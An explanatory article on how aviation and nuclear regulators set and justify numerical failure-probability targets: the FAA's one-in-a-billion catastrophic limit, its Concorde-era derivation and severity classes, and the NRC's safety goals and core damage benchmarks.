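# Extremely improbable failures: probability targets in aircraft and nuclear reactor certification, and why learned AI systems cannot yet meet them

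## What a failure-rate target says

A failure-rate target sets how rare a dangerous failure must be before a regulator will accept a machine. Aviation and nuclear power have used such targets for decades. Makers of large airliners try to show that each way equipment failures could destroy the aircraft will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, uses a benchmark of less than one accident with serious damage to the nuclear fuel per 10,000 years of running a reactor. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed targets of this kind for AI systems.

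Such targets exist because no design has zero risk. Adding a second or third hydraulic system makes a total loss of hydraulics less likely, but no number of systems makes it impossible, and each one adds weight and can itself fail. The designer has to stop somewhere, and someone with authority has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For reactors, American officials long made that decision without a numerical target. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that designers and operators should reduce the probability of an accident to "an acceptable minimum", and left the minimum to expert judgement. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, officials did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?", and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating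 the risk of ordinary water-cooled reactors.

### Who decides

The maker of a new airliner applies to a national authority for a type certificate, which approves the design and so covers every aircraft of that type. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The applicant must use analysis, ground tests, simulators and flight tests to show that the design complies with each rule, and the FAA decides whether it does. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, which covers equipment and systems, is the relevant rule here. The FAA advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one way to comply with it.

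The applicant lists the aircraft's failure conditions and grades each one by severity. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants that one or more failures or errors can cause, such as the loss of all flight instruments. A major failure condition significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous one cuts the margins by a large amount, or seriously injures or kills a few people. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. More severe failure conditions have to be rarer, and a catastrophic one has to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type.

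The regulation uses the phrase "extremely improbable", but the number, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, comes from the circular, which does not have the force of law. The FAA treats a calculated figure that meets this target as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. The regulation also forbids a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

Reactor licensing uses a vaguer standard. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator, now the NRC, to find that a plant will give "adequate protection" to the public, but leaves the regulator to define the term. NRC staff review the application, opponents can contest it at a hearing, and the independent experts of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advise the agency's commissioners. There are now three routes to a licence. Part 50 of the regulations has two steps (a construction permit,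 then an operating licence) and Part 52 has one. In spring 2026 the NRC added Part 53 for designs that do not fit rules written for large water-cooled reactors (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026).

The NRC's licensing procedure is changing fast. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a timetable meant to finish most hearings in about a year, without changing the standards applicants must meet. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a rule that limits the advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and other safety-significant questions.

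In 1990 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to use the safety goals to judge the regulations as a whole, not to license individual plants. They called adequate protection a case-by-case finding about a particular plant and site, and thought the risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A later NRC memorandum told the staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. So a reactor whose calculated risk was somewhat worse than the benchmark would not fail on that ground alone.

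### From a rate to a chance of failure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total running time. If a thousand pumps run for a thousand hours each and ten of them fail, the rate is roughly ten per million hours, or 1 in 100,000 per hour. For reactors, running time is usually measured in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

To turn a rate into a chance of failure, engineers usually assume that the rate stays constant. Call it λ, and cut a running time t into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that quantity multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner the product approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure by time t is therefore

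P = 1 − e^(−λt)

This is the exponential model. When λt is small, P is very nearly λt, so people multiply the rate by the time. At λt = 0.1 the exact probability is 0.095, and this approximation is within about 5 percent of it. At λt = 1 the approximation gives a probability of 100 percent, but the true figure is 63 percent.

The FAA circular uses the shortcut for latent failures, which stay unnoticed until an inspection or a further failure reveals them. Under the circular, one acceptable way to control such a failure is to keep its rate multiplied by the time it could go unnoticed at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup valve that fails once in a million hours would then need to be checked at least every thousand hours.

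A constant failure rate assumes that a valve that has worked for 20,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real parts wear out, and some fail early because of manufacturing flaws, so the assumption is reasonable only after the early failures and before wear-out begins. Engineers help keep it reasonable by retiring parts before they wear out, and the FAA lists life limits among its techniques for fail-safe design.

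A rate of one failure in a billion hours is an average of one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running, since a year has about 8,766 hours. The failure is as likely in the first hour as in any later one. By the formula above, a single machine that ran for 114,000 years would have a 63 percent chance of suffering the failure at least once.

### Per what?

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any one aircraft flies, but a fleet accumulates hours quickly. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. If one particular catastrophic failure condition has a rate of exactly one in a billion per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09. The chance of at least one is about 9 percent, which fits the phrase "extremely improbable" reasonably well.

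The target applies to each failure condition separately, and an airliner has many. The figure of one in a billion came from dividing a limit for the whole aircraft among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the limits as one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together and one in a billion for each condition. If all hundred conditions occurred at exactly the limiting rate, we would expect nine catastrophes in the invented fleet. That is a worst case, since a design may do better than the limit on any condition, and the FAA denies that its values are goals or expectations for the accident rate. Still, reading "one in a billion" as the chance per hour that an airliner crashes understates the limit for all systems by a factor of a hundred, and even that limit excludes pilot error, weather and anything else outside the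 aircraft's systems.

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is likely to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, analysts usually calculate the failure's probability for a flight of average length and divide by that flight's duration. Averaging over the whole flight can understate the risk of a failure that matters only during a short phase, such as landing. Each flight has one landing, but dividing the probability of a landing failure by the length of a ten-hour flight makes it look ten times rarer than it would on a one-hour flight. For such failures, the FAA applies the limit per flight and divides by one hour, whatever the flight's length.

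Reactor figures also depend on the unit. A core damage frequency (the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel) of 1 in 10,000 is a small risk for one plant, but a hundred such plants running for 40 years would have about a one in three chance of at least one such accident. The risk to someone living beside a plant is much smaller than the core damage frequency, because the fuel has to melt, radioactive material has to escape the containment building, and enough of it has to reach that person. The NRC's two quantitative health objectives, which limit the added risk of death near a plant, are therefore expressed as risk per person.

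| What has to be rare | Level | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| One major failure condition of an aircraft | On the order of 1 in 100,000 or less | Flight hour |
| One hazardous failure condition | On the order of 1 in 10 million or less | Flight hour |
| One catastrophic failure condition | On the order of 1 in 1 billion or less | Flight hour |
| All catastrophic failure conditions of one aircraft together (the assumption behind the row above) | 1 in 10 million | Flight hour |
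| Core damage at a reactor | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1 million | Reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within 1 mile of a plant, from a reactor accident | At most 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents | Person |
| Fatal cancer among people within 10 miles, from the plant's operation | At most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes | Person |

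Comparing the aircraft and nuclear targets number for number means little. The nuclear benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year comes to about 1.1 in 100 million per hour, which is eleven times laxer than the aircraft figure for one catastrophic failure condition but about nine times stricter than the figure for all of them together. The targets also cover different harms, since a catastrophic failure condition by definition kills several people and core damage may kill nobody. Exposure differs too, because a passenger flies for perhaps 50 hours a year, while someone living near a reactor is there day and night.

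The aircraft and reactor calculations also cover different things. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes, and lets an analyst assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable. The NRC's guidance on estimating changes in core damage frequency calls for including external events, such as earthquakes, where the information exists.

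### Random failures and systematic faults

The exponential model suits things that break, such as relays that stick, seals that crack and resistors that burn out. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a large population of relays under similar conditions fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate from maintenance records.

A systematic fault is a mistake in requirements, design or code. It involves no wear, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Suppose a programmer stores the time since power-up, in hundredths of a second, in a signed 32-bit integer. The counter passes its largest possible value, 2,147,483,647, after about 248 and a half days. If the program cannot handle the overflow, every unit left on that long will fail, and a unit restarted each week never will. An identical backup unit switched on at the same time as the main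 one will fail at the same moment. The chance that the program fails in its next hour is zero or one, depending on how long it has been running.

Dividing the number of such failures in a large fleet by the hours flown would still give a rate, but that rate would depend as much on how airlines use the equipment as on the equipment itself, and a change in maintenance habits could suddenly multiply it. The FAA defines an error in requirements, design or implementation as a possible cause of a failure, not as a failure itself. For errors in complex systems, it relies on development assurance, which consists of planned checks on how engineers specified, built and verified the system. These checks become stricter as the possible consequences become worse.

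### Measured and calculated probabilities

The pump rate above was measured by counting failures. Nobody can measure a rate of one failure per billion hours this way before an aircraft enters service. Under the exponential model, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate meets the target would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

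Analysts therefore calculate the figure in a safety analysis by combining measured failure rates for parts in a model of how the parts work together. Those rates are often imprecise, so the FAA writes "on the order of" and accepts up to three in a billion as close enough. Analysts also assume things that no count of events directly supports, for instance that two failures are independent or that the list of failure combinations is complete. The result expresses a degree of belief, which is how strongly the evidence and assumptions together support expecting the event.

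Nuclear practice shows this more clearly, because the NRC's safety goal policy uses mean estimates. If an analyst thinks a plant's true core damage frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the mean is about 1 in 20,000, which the analyst is sure is not the true value. The mean is still a sensible number to act on, but it reflects the analyst's ignorance as well as the plant, so new knowledge can change it even when the plant stays the same. In 1987 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk, which it blamed on poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and the inevitable gaps in any analysis. It still expected the calculations to improve decisions.

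The FAA gives experience more weight than calculation when the two conflict. It does not accept that a failure condition is extremely improbable if relevant experience indicates that it can happen, even if its calculated probability is below one in a billion.

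## How aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour

British officials derived the figure of one in a billion per flight hour from a rough accident rate while certifying Concorde. The FAA later adopted it.

### Before the number

Early airworthiness codes mostly prescribed design details. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain from jamming. Such rules suited aircraft whose systems were simple and mostly self-contained, so the failure of one rarely affected another. The main exception was the electrical supply, because several other systems depended on it.

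American regulators judged systems by a "single fault" criterion, under which an engineer assumed that one thing had failed and checked that the aircraft could still fly and land. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) calls the name a misnomer because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and any further faults the first one might cause.

Automatic landing systems changed this in the early 1960s. They had so many connections and dependencies that their safety was not obvious, and detailed design rules would have constrained their designers too much. Regulators instead began to specify how safe a system had to be and left its designers to show, by analysis and tests, that it was. Concorde's advanced, complex systems made the need for such safety objectives more urgent.

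### The derivation from accident rates

The FAA recounts the British reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 circular. When officials wrote Concorde's airworthiness standard, they took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. Severe accidents caused by Concorde's systems should therefore be rarer than one per 10 million flight hours.

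At first, the only numerical limit for catastrophe was on the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions. The Concorde standard gave numerical limits for less severe failure conditions but none for an individual catastrophic one, because it was based on a different principle, that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

A limit on the sum proved awkward to apply. Nobody could tell whether a design met it until analysts had worked through every hazard on the aircraft and added up the results. During Concorde's certification the British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions in its systems, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

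(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

This figure then became part of the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the general British code.

None of the inputs was precise. Vincent starts from a different figure, roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. If system failures caused a tenth of those, their rate was four per 10 million hours. In his account, regulators set the target at one per 10 million because a new objective ought to improve safety. The target therefore matches the existing rate of system-caused accidents in the first account but is a fourfold improvement on that rate in Vincent's. The two accounts use different periods and may count accidents differently, but in both the target is a round number whose first digit means little.

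The figure of one hundred catastrophic failure conditions is weaker still, because it was assumed rather than counted. The number also depends on how finely an analyst divides the conditions. Vincent remarks that few conditions at the level of the whole aircraft can lead to catastrophe, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays while flying on instruments. Yet many different system failures could lead to a loss of control, and each one that an analyst treats as a separate failure condition gets its own allowance of one in a billion. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would meet the target for each one but reach three times the original limit for all systems combined.

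### How the figure entered the American rules

The FAA rewrote section 25.1309 in 1970 to require engineers to consider multiple faults as well as single ones. The new text used probability terms such as "extremely improbable", but the FAA gave no numbers for them until the 1982 circular. By then, designers had given aircraft systems many more functions that flight depended on. The FAA's main aim was to keep the growing number of such systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

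In 1982, the FAA classed aircraft functions as non-essential, essential or critical. A function was critical if its failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such failure conditions had to be extremely improbable, with a probability on the order of one in a billion or less. The FAA described these events as so unlikely that engineers need not consider them ever to occur, unless their judgement required it. It also let the numerical probability ranges overlap, because probability estimates are inexact.

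In its 1988 revision, the FAA classified the failure conditions themselves as minor, major or catastrophic. It also defined "extremely improbable" in terms of the life of a type's whole fleet, as the current rule does. The major class was very broad. Its permitted probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 down to about one in a billion, so applicants had to agree a figure with the FAA for each major failure condition. European regulators had kept the British code's separate "hazardous" class, while the FAA referred only to the more severe major conditions.

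An advisory committee later drafted a revision, the "Arsenal" version, that split the major class in two. The FAA says it accepted this draft for more than a decade by finding in individual cases that a design was as safe as the existing rule required. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the hazardous class to the regulation, defined the probability terms, and set new limits on latent failures.

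The term "extremely remote" has two meanings in American aviation regulations. Regulations dating back to 1945 used it for what the FAA now calls "extremely improbable". Since 2024, "extremely remote failure condition" has referred to the less strict limit on hazardous conditions, but two older sections still use "extremely remote" in its original sense.

### The severity ladder

The current scale sorts failure conditions that affect safety into four classes. Each class has a probability limit stated in words, and the FAA gives a corresponding number for applicants who calculate the probability.

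| Severity | Typical effect | Verbal limit | What the limit means | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | May occur one or more times in the life of each aircraft | On the order of 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or distress and possibly injuries | Remote | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type | On the order of 1 in 100,000 or less |
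| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | May occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet of the type | On the order of 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet of the type | On the order of 1 in 1 billion or less |

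Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred. Applicants do not have to calculate probabilities for minor conditions, because the FAA considers ordinary industry practice enough to meet the limit. Failures that have no effect on safety, such as loss of in-flight entertainment, have no limit.

A failure's class depends on its effect, not on whether the rules require the equipment. Airliners must carry a transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, but losing it may be only a minor failure condition. An autopilot may be optional, but its failure could still cause a catastrophe. Analysts must also consider circumstances that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather, and failures that are minor on their own but hazardous together.

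The boundaries between classes also involve judgement. When the FAA proposed its 2024 rule, the regulator Transport Canada argued that any failure condition that kills someone should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, partly to stay consistent with industry practice and the European definition. A failure that kills one passenger can therefore be classed as hazardous and allowed to be a hundred times more likely than one that kills two.

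The tolerance in "on the order of" also depends on the class of failure condition. Catastrophic and hazardous conditions may exceed their targets by a factor of three, so a catastrophic condition can pass at three in a billion, but major conditions may exceed theirs only by a factor of two. The FAA may allow a larger factor in particular cases, because many details of the method affect the result at very low probabilities.

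### No single failure may be catastrophic

The one-in-a-billion target applies alongside an older principle called fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any single part or connection can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and must design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. If the failure of one valve would bring down the aircraft, the applicant cannot justify the design by calculating that the valve fails only once in a trillion hours.

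As a narrow exception, an applicant may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur. The FAA does not allow probability calculations in that argument. In 1988 it wrote that service experience without the failure might be extensive but "can never be enough" to establish that conclusion.

The reason for being so strict becomes clearer when one asks what evidence could support the number. To show directly that one valve fails less than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of testing. Now suppose that a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail on the same one-hour flight, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can measure rates of that size. The probability that both fail is

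(1 in 100,000) × (1 in 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

which is ten times better than the target. The fail-safe rule thus pushes designers towards arrangements in which they can at least measure the separate rates. The multiplication is valid only if the failures really are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

Designers usually need more than one technique to meet the rule. They can add a backup, keep it physically separate so that a fire or leak does not disable both systems, and warn the crew when one fails. They can also limit the damage that a failed part can do.

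This principle entered section 25.1309 in 1965, but the FAA accidentally removed it in the 1970 rewrite, as the agency acknowledged when it proposed the recent changes. The FAA kept fail-safe design in its guidance, and explicitly banned catastrophic single failures in flight controls in 1970 and in engine installations in 1977. It did not restore the ban to section 25.1309 until its 2024 rule.

The 2024 rule includes a new section on the loads that failed systems can put on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada wanted the section to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with the FAA that it should cover them. The FAA kept them in, saying that it had long refused to accept a single failure as extremely improbable and that leaving them out would reduce safety.

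But banning single failures is not enough. In 1991 a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft crashed, killing 223 people. Unnoticed contamination in a control valve had left the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe, and the crew had no way of knowing it. The second failure was a short circuit. Cases like this prompted the 2024 limits on latent failures.

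The probability requirement does not cover bursting engine rotors, debris from a broken propeller, or jammed flight controls. The FAA considers numerical probabilities impractical for jammed controls. For all three, other regulations prescribe what the aircraft must withstand or how engineers must reduce the danger.

### Why the number alone does not suffice

Where the probability requirement does apply, applicants to the FAA must justify the inputs to their calculation and support the result with engineering judgement, tests or experience with similar equipment. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

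A probability calculation is not always necessary either. For a very simple, conventional installation, the FAA may accept experienced engineering judgement that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable. It may do the same for a complex system if the applicant can establish that the system is very similar to one that already complies.

The one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures applies only to causes that the FAA calls "statistically controllable", such as parts that fail at a known rate. A system can therefore meet the target and still contain a design error that makes such a failure likely.

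This helps explain why the FAA says in its 2024 circular that the values are not accident-rate goals, even though the British started from an accident rate. The FAA uses the values to judge one part of a safety analysis, and never adds up a finished aircraft's failure conditions to predict how often the type will crash. It keeps the Concorde values because, in its view, experience has shown that the whole approach, including fail-safe design and judgement, gives acceptable safety. This doesn't establish how much the values themselves contribute.

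### The derivation from fleet life

The figure of one in a billion can also be derived from the definition of "extremely improbable" instead of the accident record. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, imagines a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Rushby then supposes that each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, which again makes a hundred. If none of these failures is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour.

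If each failure condition occurs at exactly one in a billion per flight hour, its expected number of occurrences over the fleet's life is 0.01, which comfortably fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable." But the expected number for all hundred conditions together is one, which means a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. For the fleet to be likely to have no such accidents, the average rate per condition would have to be well below the limit.

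Both derivations arrive at one in 10 million hours and then divide by a hundred, but they agree partly by coincidence. The British version bases the one in 10 million on how often aircraft crashed, while Rushby's bases it on the size of his example fleet, and a larger fleet would give a stricter target.

Modern fleets can be much larger. If a type has 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 450 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would be expected to occur 0.45 times in those hours, with a 36 percent chance of occurring at least once. It is hard to say that nobody should anticipate an event with those odds. At three in a billion, which the FAA can still accept, the expected number rises to 1.35 and the chance of at least one occurrence to 74 percent. In a fleet this size, a condition can therefore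 meet the numerical limit without meeting the verbal requirement that it not be anticipated.

Applying Rushby's reasoning to this fleet would lower the limit for each of a hundred conditions to about one in 45 billion per hour. The FAA has not adjusted the figure in this way. It once meant the term "extremely improbable" to describe a condthat nobody expects to occur on any type of airliner covered by the standard. In practice, the FAA assesses one type certificate at a time, so it asks applicants to consider only the fleet of that type.

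Most catastrophic failure conditions plausibly have rates well below the limit, because designers who add a backup to satisfy the fail-safe rule often get far more reliability than they need. The pair of parts in the earlier example had a rate of one in 10 billion, which would reduce the expected number of catastrophes from that condition in the large fleet to 0.045. But the rule does not guarantee such a margin, since a condition exactly at the limit also complies. With a hundred conditions, the expected number of catastrophes in the large fleet would fall below one only if their average rate were less than a forty-fifth of the limit. Very low calculated rates also depend most heavily on the assumption that parts fail independently.

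The verbal definition gives the FAA another safeguard because it requires the applicant to provide convincing evidence that the condition will not occur in the fleet's life. For an aircraft type that will sell in the thousands, a calculated probability just below the limit should not be enough to show this.

### Smaller aircraft and air taxis

The one-in-a-billion target applies to large airliners. For small aeroplanes, FAA guidance sets targets by class, from one in a million per flight hour for light single-engined piston aircraft to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. For the lightest class, the FAA repeated the British calculation with different inputs: about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, a tenth of such accidents caused by aircraft systems, and ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of a hundred.

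Electric air taxis carry few passengers but may fly over crowded cities. Vincent reported in 2021 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply the airliner figure of one in a billion per flight hour to those that carry passengers over congested areas. Minor failures in these aircraft could occur as often as once in a thousand flight hours, the same limit as for airliners. The US FAA certifies air taxis that take off vertically and cruise on wings as a special class, with requirements drawn largely from its existing rules for aeroplanes and helicopters.

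## How nuclear regulation arrived at its health objectives and core damage frequency

British aviation officials based their target on how often airliners crashed. Reactor regulators had too few accidents to do the same, so the NRC started from the risks that people near a plant already face, such as car crashes and cancer, and limited how much a reactor could add to them. The benchmark for core damage came from a separate argument. The NRC left it out of its final policy in 1986 but restored it in 1990.

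### From Farmer's criterion to one in a million

Early reactor regulators picked a few hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and checked that the public would still be safe. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority instead suggested a numerical criterion that set an acceptable frequency for accidents according to their consequences. He measured the consequences in curies of iodine-131 released, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. On a graph of frequency against size of release, such a criterion is a downward-sloping line, and any accident above the line is too frequent for its size.

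American proposals in the 1970s used a single point instead of a line. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that accidents exposing people to more than the doses in the siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give an average American about 0.3 rem a year.) In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave Congress the same figure, but for an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The committee's standard was much looser, because a dose of 25 rem makes nobody acutely ill, while such a crash can kill a hundred people.

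### Three Mile Island and the 1980 proposal

In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Two months later the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. It conceded that engineering judgement would often be the only or main basis for a decision, but thought that numerical goals would give that judgement a yardstick. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry urged the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly, and it agreed to write a policy.

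The committee sent the NRC a trial set of goals in October 1980. According to the NRC's history of the policy, each limit on risk had an upper level that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. For large-scale melting of the fuel, the goal was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This figure partly reflects what engineers could hope to demonstrate. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a plant did much better, because sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures were so hard to analyse. Because of this doubt, it set a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release, so that safety would not rest entirely on preventing the melt.

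The committee used coal as its comparison for deaths across the whole population. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated at the time to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. The committee set the upper limit for a nuclear plant at 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and the goal at fewer than two. Its limits on early deaths were five times stricter, and it gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths therefore counted as about 4,000. Even a plant that met these goals would need further improvements if they cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

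Industry groups made their own proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested an individual risk of death below 1 in 100,000 a year and the same 1 in 10,000 for serious core damage. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year on the individual risk of death, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. Starr argued that protecting the owners' investment would often require more safety than protecting public health.

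### What the NRC kept and what it dropped

The NRC published a draft policy in February 1982 and a revised one in 1983 for a two-year trial, during which it could not be used in licensing. Both versions limited the added risk of prompt death and of fatal cancer to 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. They also included the committee's core melt limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a cost-benefit test, which a safety improvement passed if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem averted. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. A filter that cost $5 million and averted 3,000 person-rem would fail, at about $1,700 per person-rem.

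The 1982 draft would have applied this cost test even to plants that already met the health limits, because it called for risks to society to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC removed that phrase in 1983 and restricted the test mainly to plants that missed one of the goals.

In its final policy of August 1986, the NRC kept only the two health limits as quantitative objectives. It dropped the figure of $1,000 per person-rem, which the advisory committee had some reason to welcome because it had warned that cost-benefit analysis might become the main factor in safety decisions. The NRC also dropped the core-melt limit, against the committee's 1985 advice to give that objective more attention.

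The NRC replaced the core-melt number with the aim of providing reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not occur at any US plant. It gave reasons beyond deaths and injuries, including evacuation, contaminated property and the loss of public confidence in nuclear power. It also asked its staff to examine a new guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

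### Why 0.1 percent, and what it comes to

The two objectives quantify the goal that people near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The NRC judged a 0.1 percent increase in risk small enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It did not claim that a larger increase would necessarily be significant. The figure of 0.1 percent is a round number chosen to be clearly small, and no calculation shows that it is better than 0.05 or 0.2 percent.

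To turn the percentages into yearly limits, the NRC needs the background risks. An average American's risk of dying in an accident is roughly 5 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of dying of cancer is roughly 2 in 1,000. The limits are therefore

0.001 × (5 in 10,000) = 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death

0.001 × (2 in 1,000) = 2 in 1 million per year for fatal cancer

Because the objectives are ratios, the limits would rise if ordinary accidents or cancer killed more people, even if the reactors had not changed. In practice, the method the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors uses fixed limits of 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million.

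For prompt death, analysts average the risk over people within 1 mile of the site boundary, because calculations suggested they would face the greatest danger. If nobody lives that close, analysts assume that one person lives a mile away, since otherwise the plant would meet the objective however dangerous it was.

The distance for cancer is 10 miles. The 1982 and 1983 versions used 50 miles, which covers 25 times the area. Most people in the larger area would receive little radiation, so including them would lower the average and make the limit easier to meet. An NRC steering group recommended the change to 10 miles after the trial, and the advisory committee agreed. One suggestion was a distance as short as 1 mile.

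The advisory committee also pointed out that the cancer objective limits the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people a plant endangers. Suppose 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant. About 200 of them die each year of cancers the plant did not cause, so the objective allows the plant to add an average of 0.2 deaths a year. An accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year could kill 2,000 of them without exceeding that average. If a million people lived in the same area, the accident could kill 20,000. The NRC's second qualitative goal concerns risks to society as a whole, but neither of its numerical objectives limits the total number of deaths.

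The NRC's use of mean estimates matters because uncertainty about small frequencies is usually lopsided, with a long tail of high values. If an analyst's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is more than ten times the median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Using the mean is therefore stricter than using the median, but less strict than requiring confidence that the true risk is below the limit. The NRC also warned in 1986 that using a mean does not remove the need to understand the uncertainties, many of which came from a lack of experience with severe accidents.

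### Core damage as a substitute for deaths

Checking the health objectives directly is laborious because an analyst has to trace an accident from the melting fuel to the people it harms. The later steps, such as where the wind carries the radioactive material and how quickly people leave, are especially uncertain and depend on the site as well as the plant. The NRC therefore wanted simpler measures based on the earlier steps.

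The guideline on large releases was the obvious candidate, but the staff tried for years to define "large" without success. In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with a frequency of one in a million, would be stricter than the health objectives by several factors of ten, and the commissioners let them stop. In 1990 the commissioners had already called a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on preventing accidents.

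The second measure, the large early release frequency, came from a 1995 industry guide. It is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before the authorities can protect people nearby. Timing matters because prompt deaths require very high doses, which people can avoid if they leave early enough. In 1997 the NRC's staff proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Existing risk studies suggested that this limit would satisfy the objective for prompt deaths without being overly cautious. It also equals the core damage benchmark multiplied by a one in ten chance that the containment fails.

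The NRC typically uses core damage frequency as a substitute for the cancer objective and large early release frequency as a substitute for the prompt-death objective. The link in each case is the conditional probability that an average person near the plant dies if the accident happens. NUREG-1860, a 2007 NRC feasibility study, used about 3 percent for prompt death after a large early release. For fatal cancer it used about 0.4 percent, pessimistically assuming that every core damage accident led to a large release.

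| | Fatal cancer | Prompt death |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute measure | Core damage frequency | Large early release frequency |
| Benchmark per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the accident kills an average person nearby | 0.4 percent | 3 percent |
| Resulting risk per year | 4 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| Health objective per year | 2 in 1 million | 5 in 10 million |

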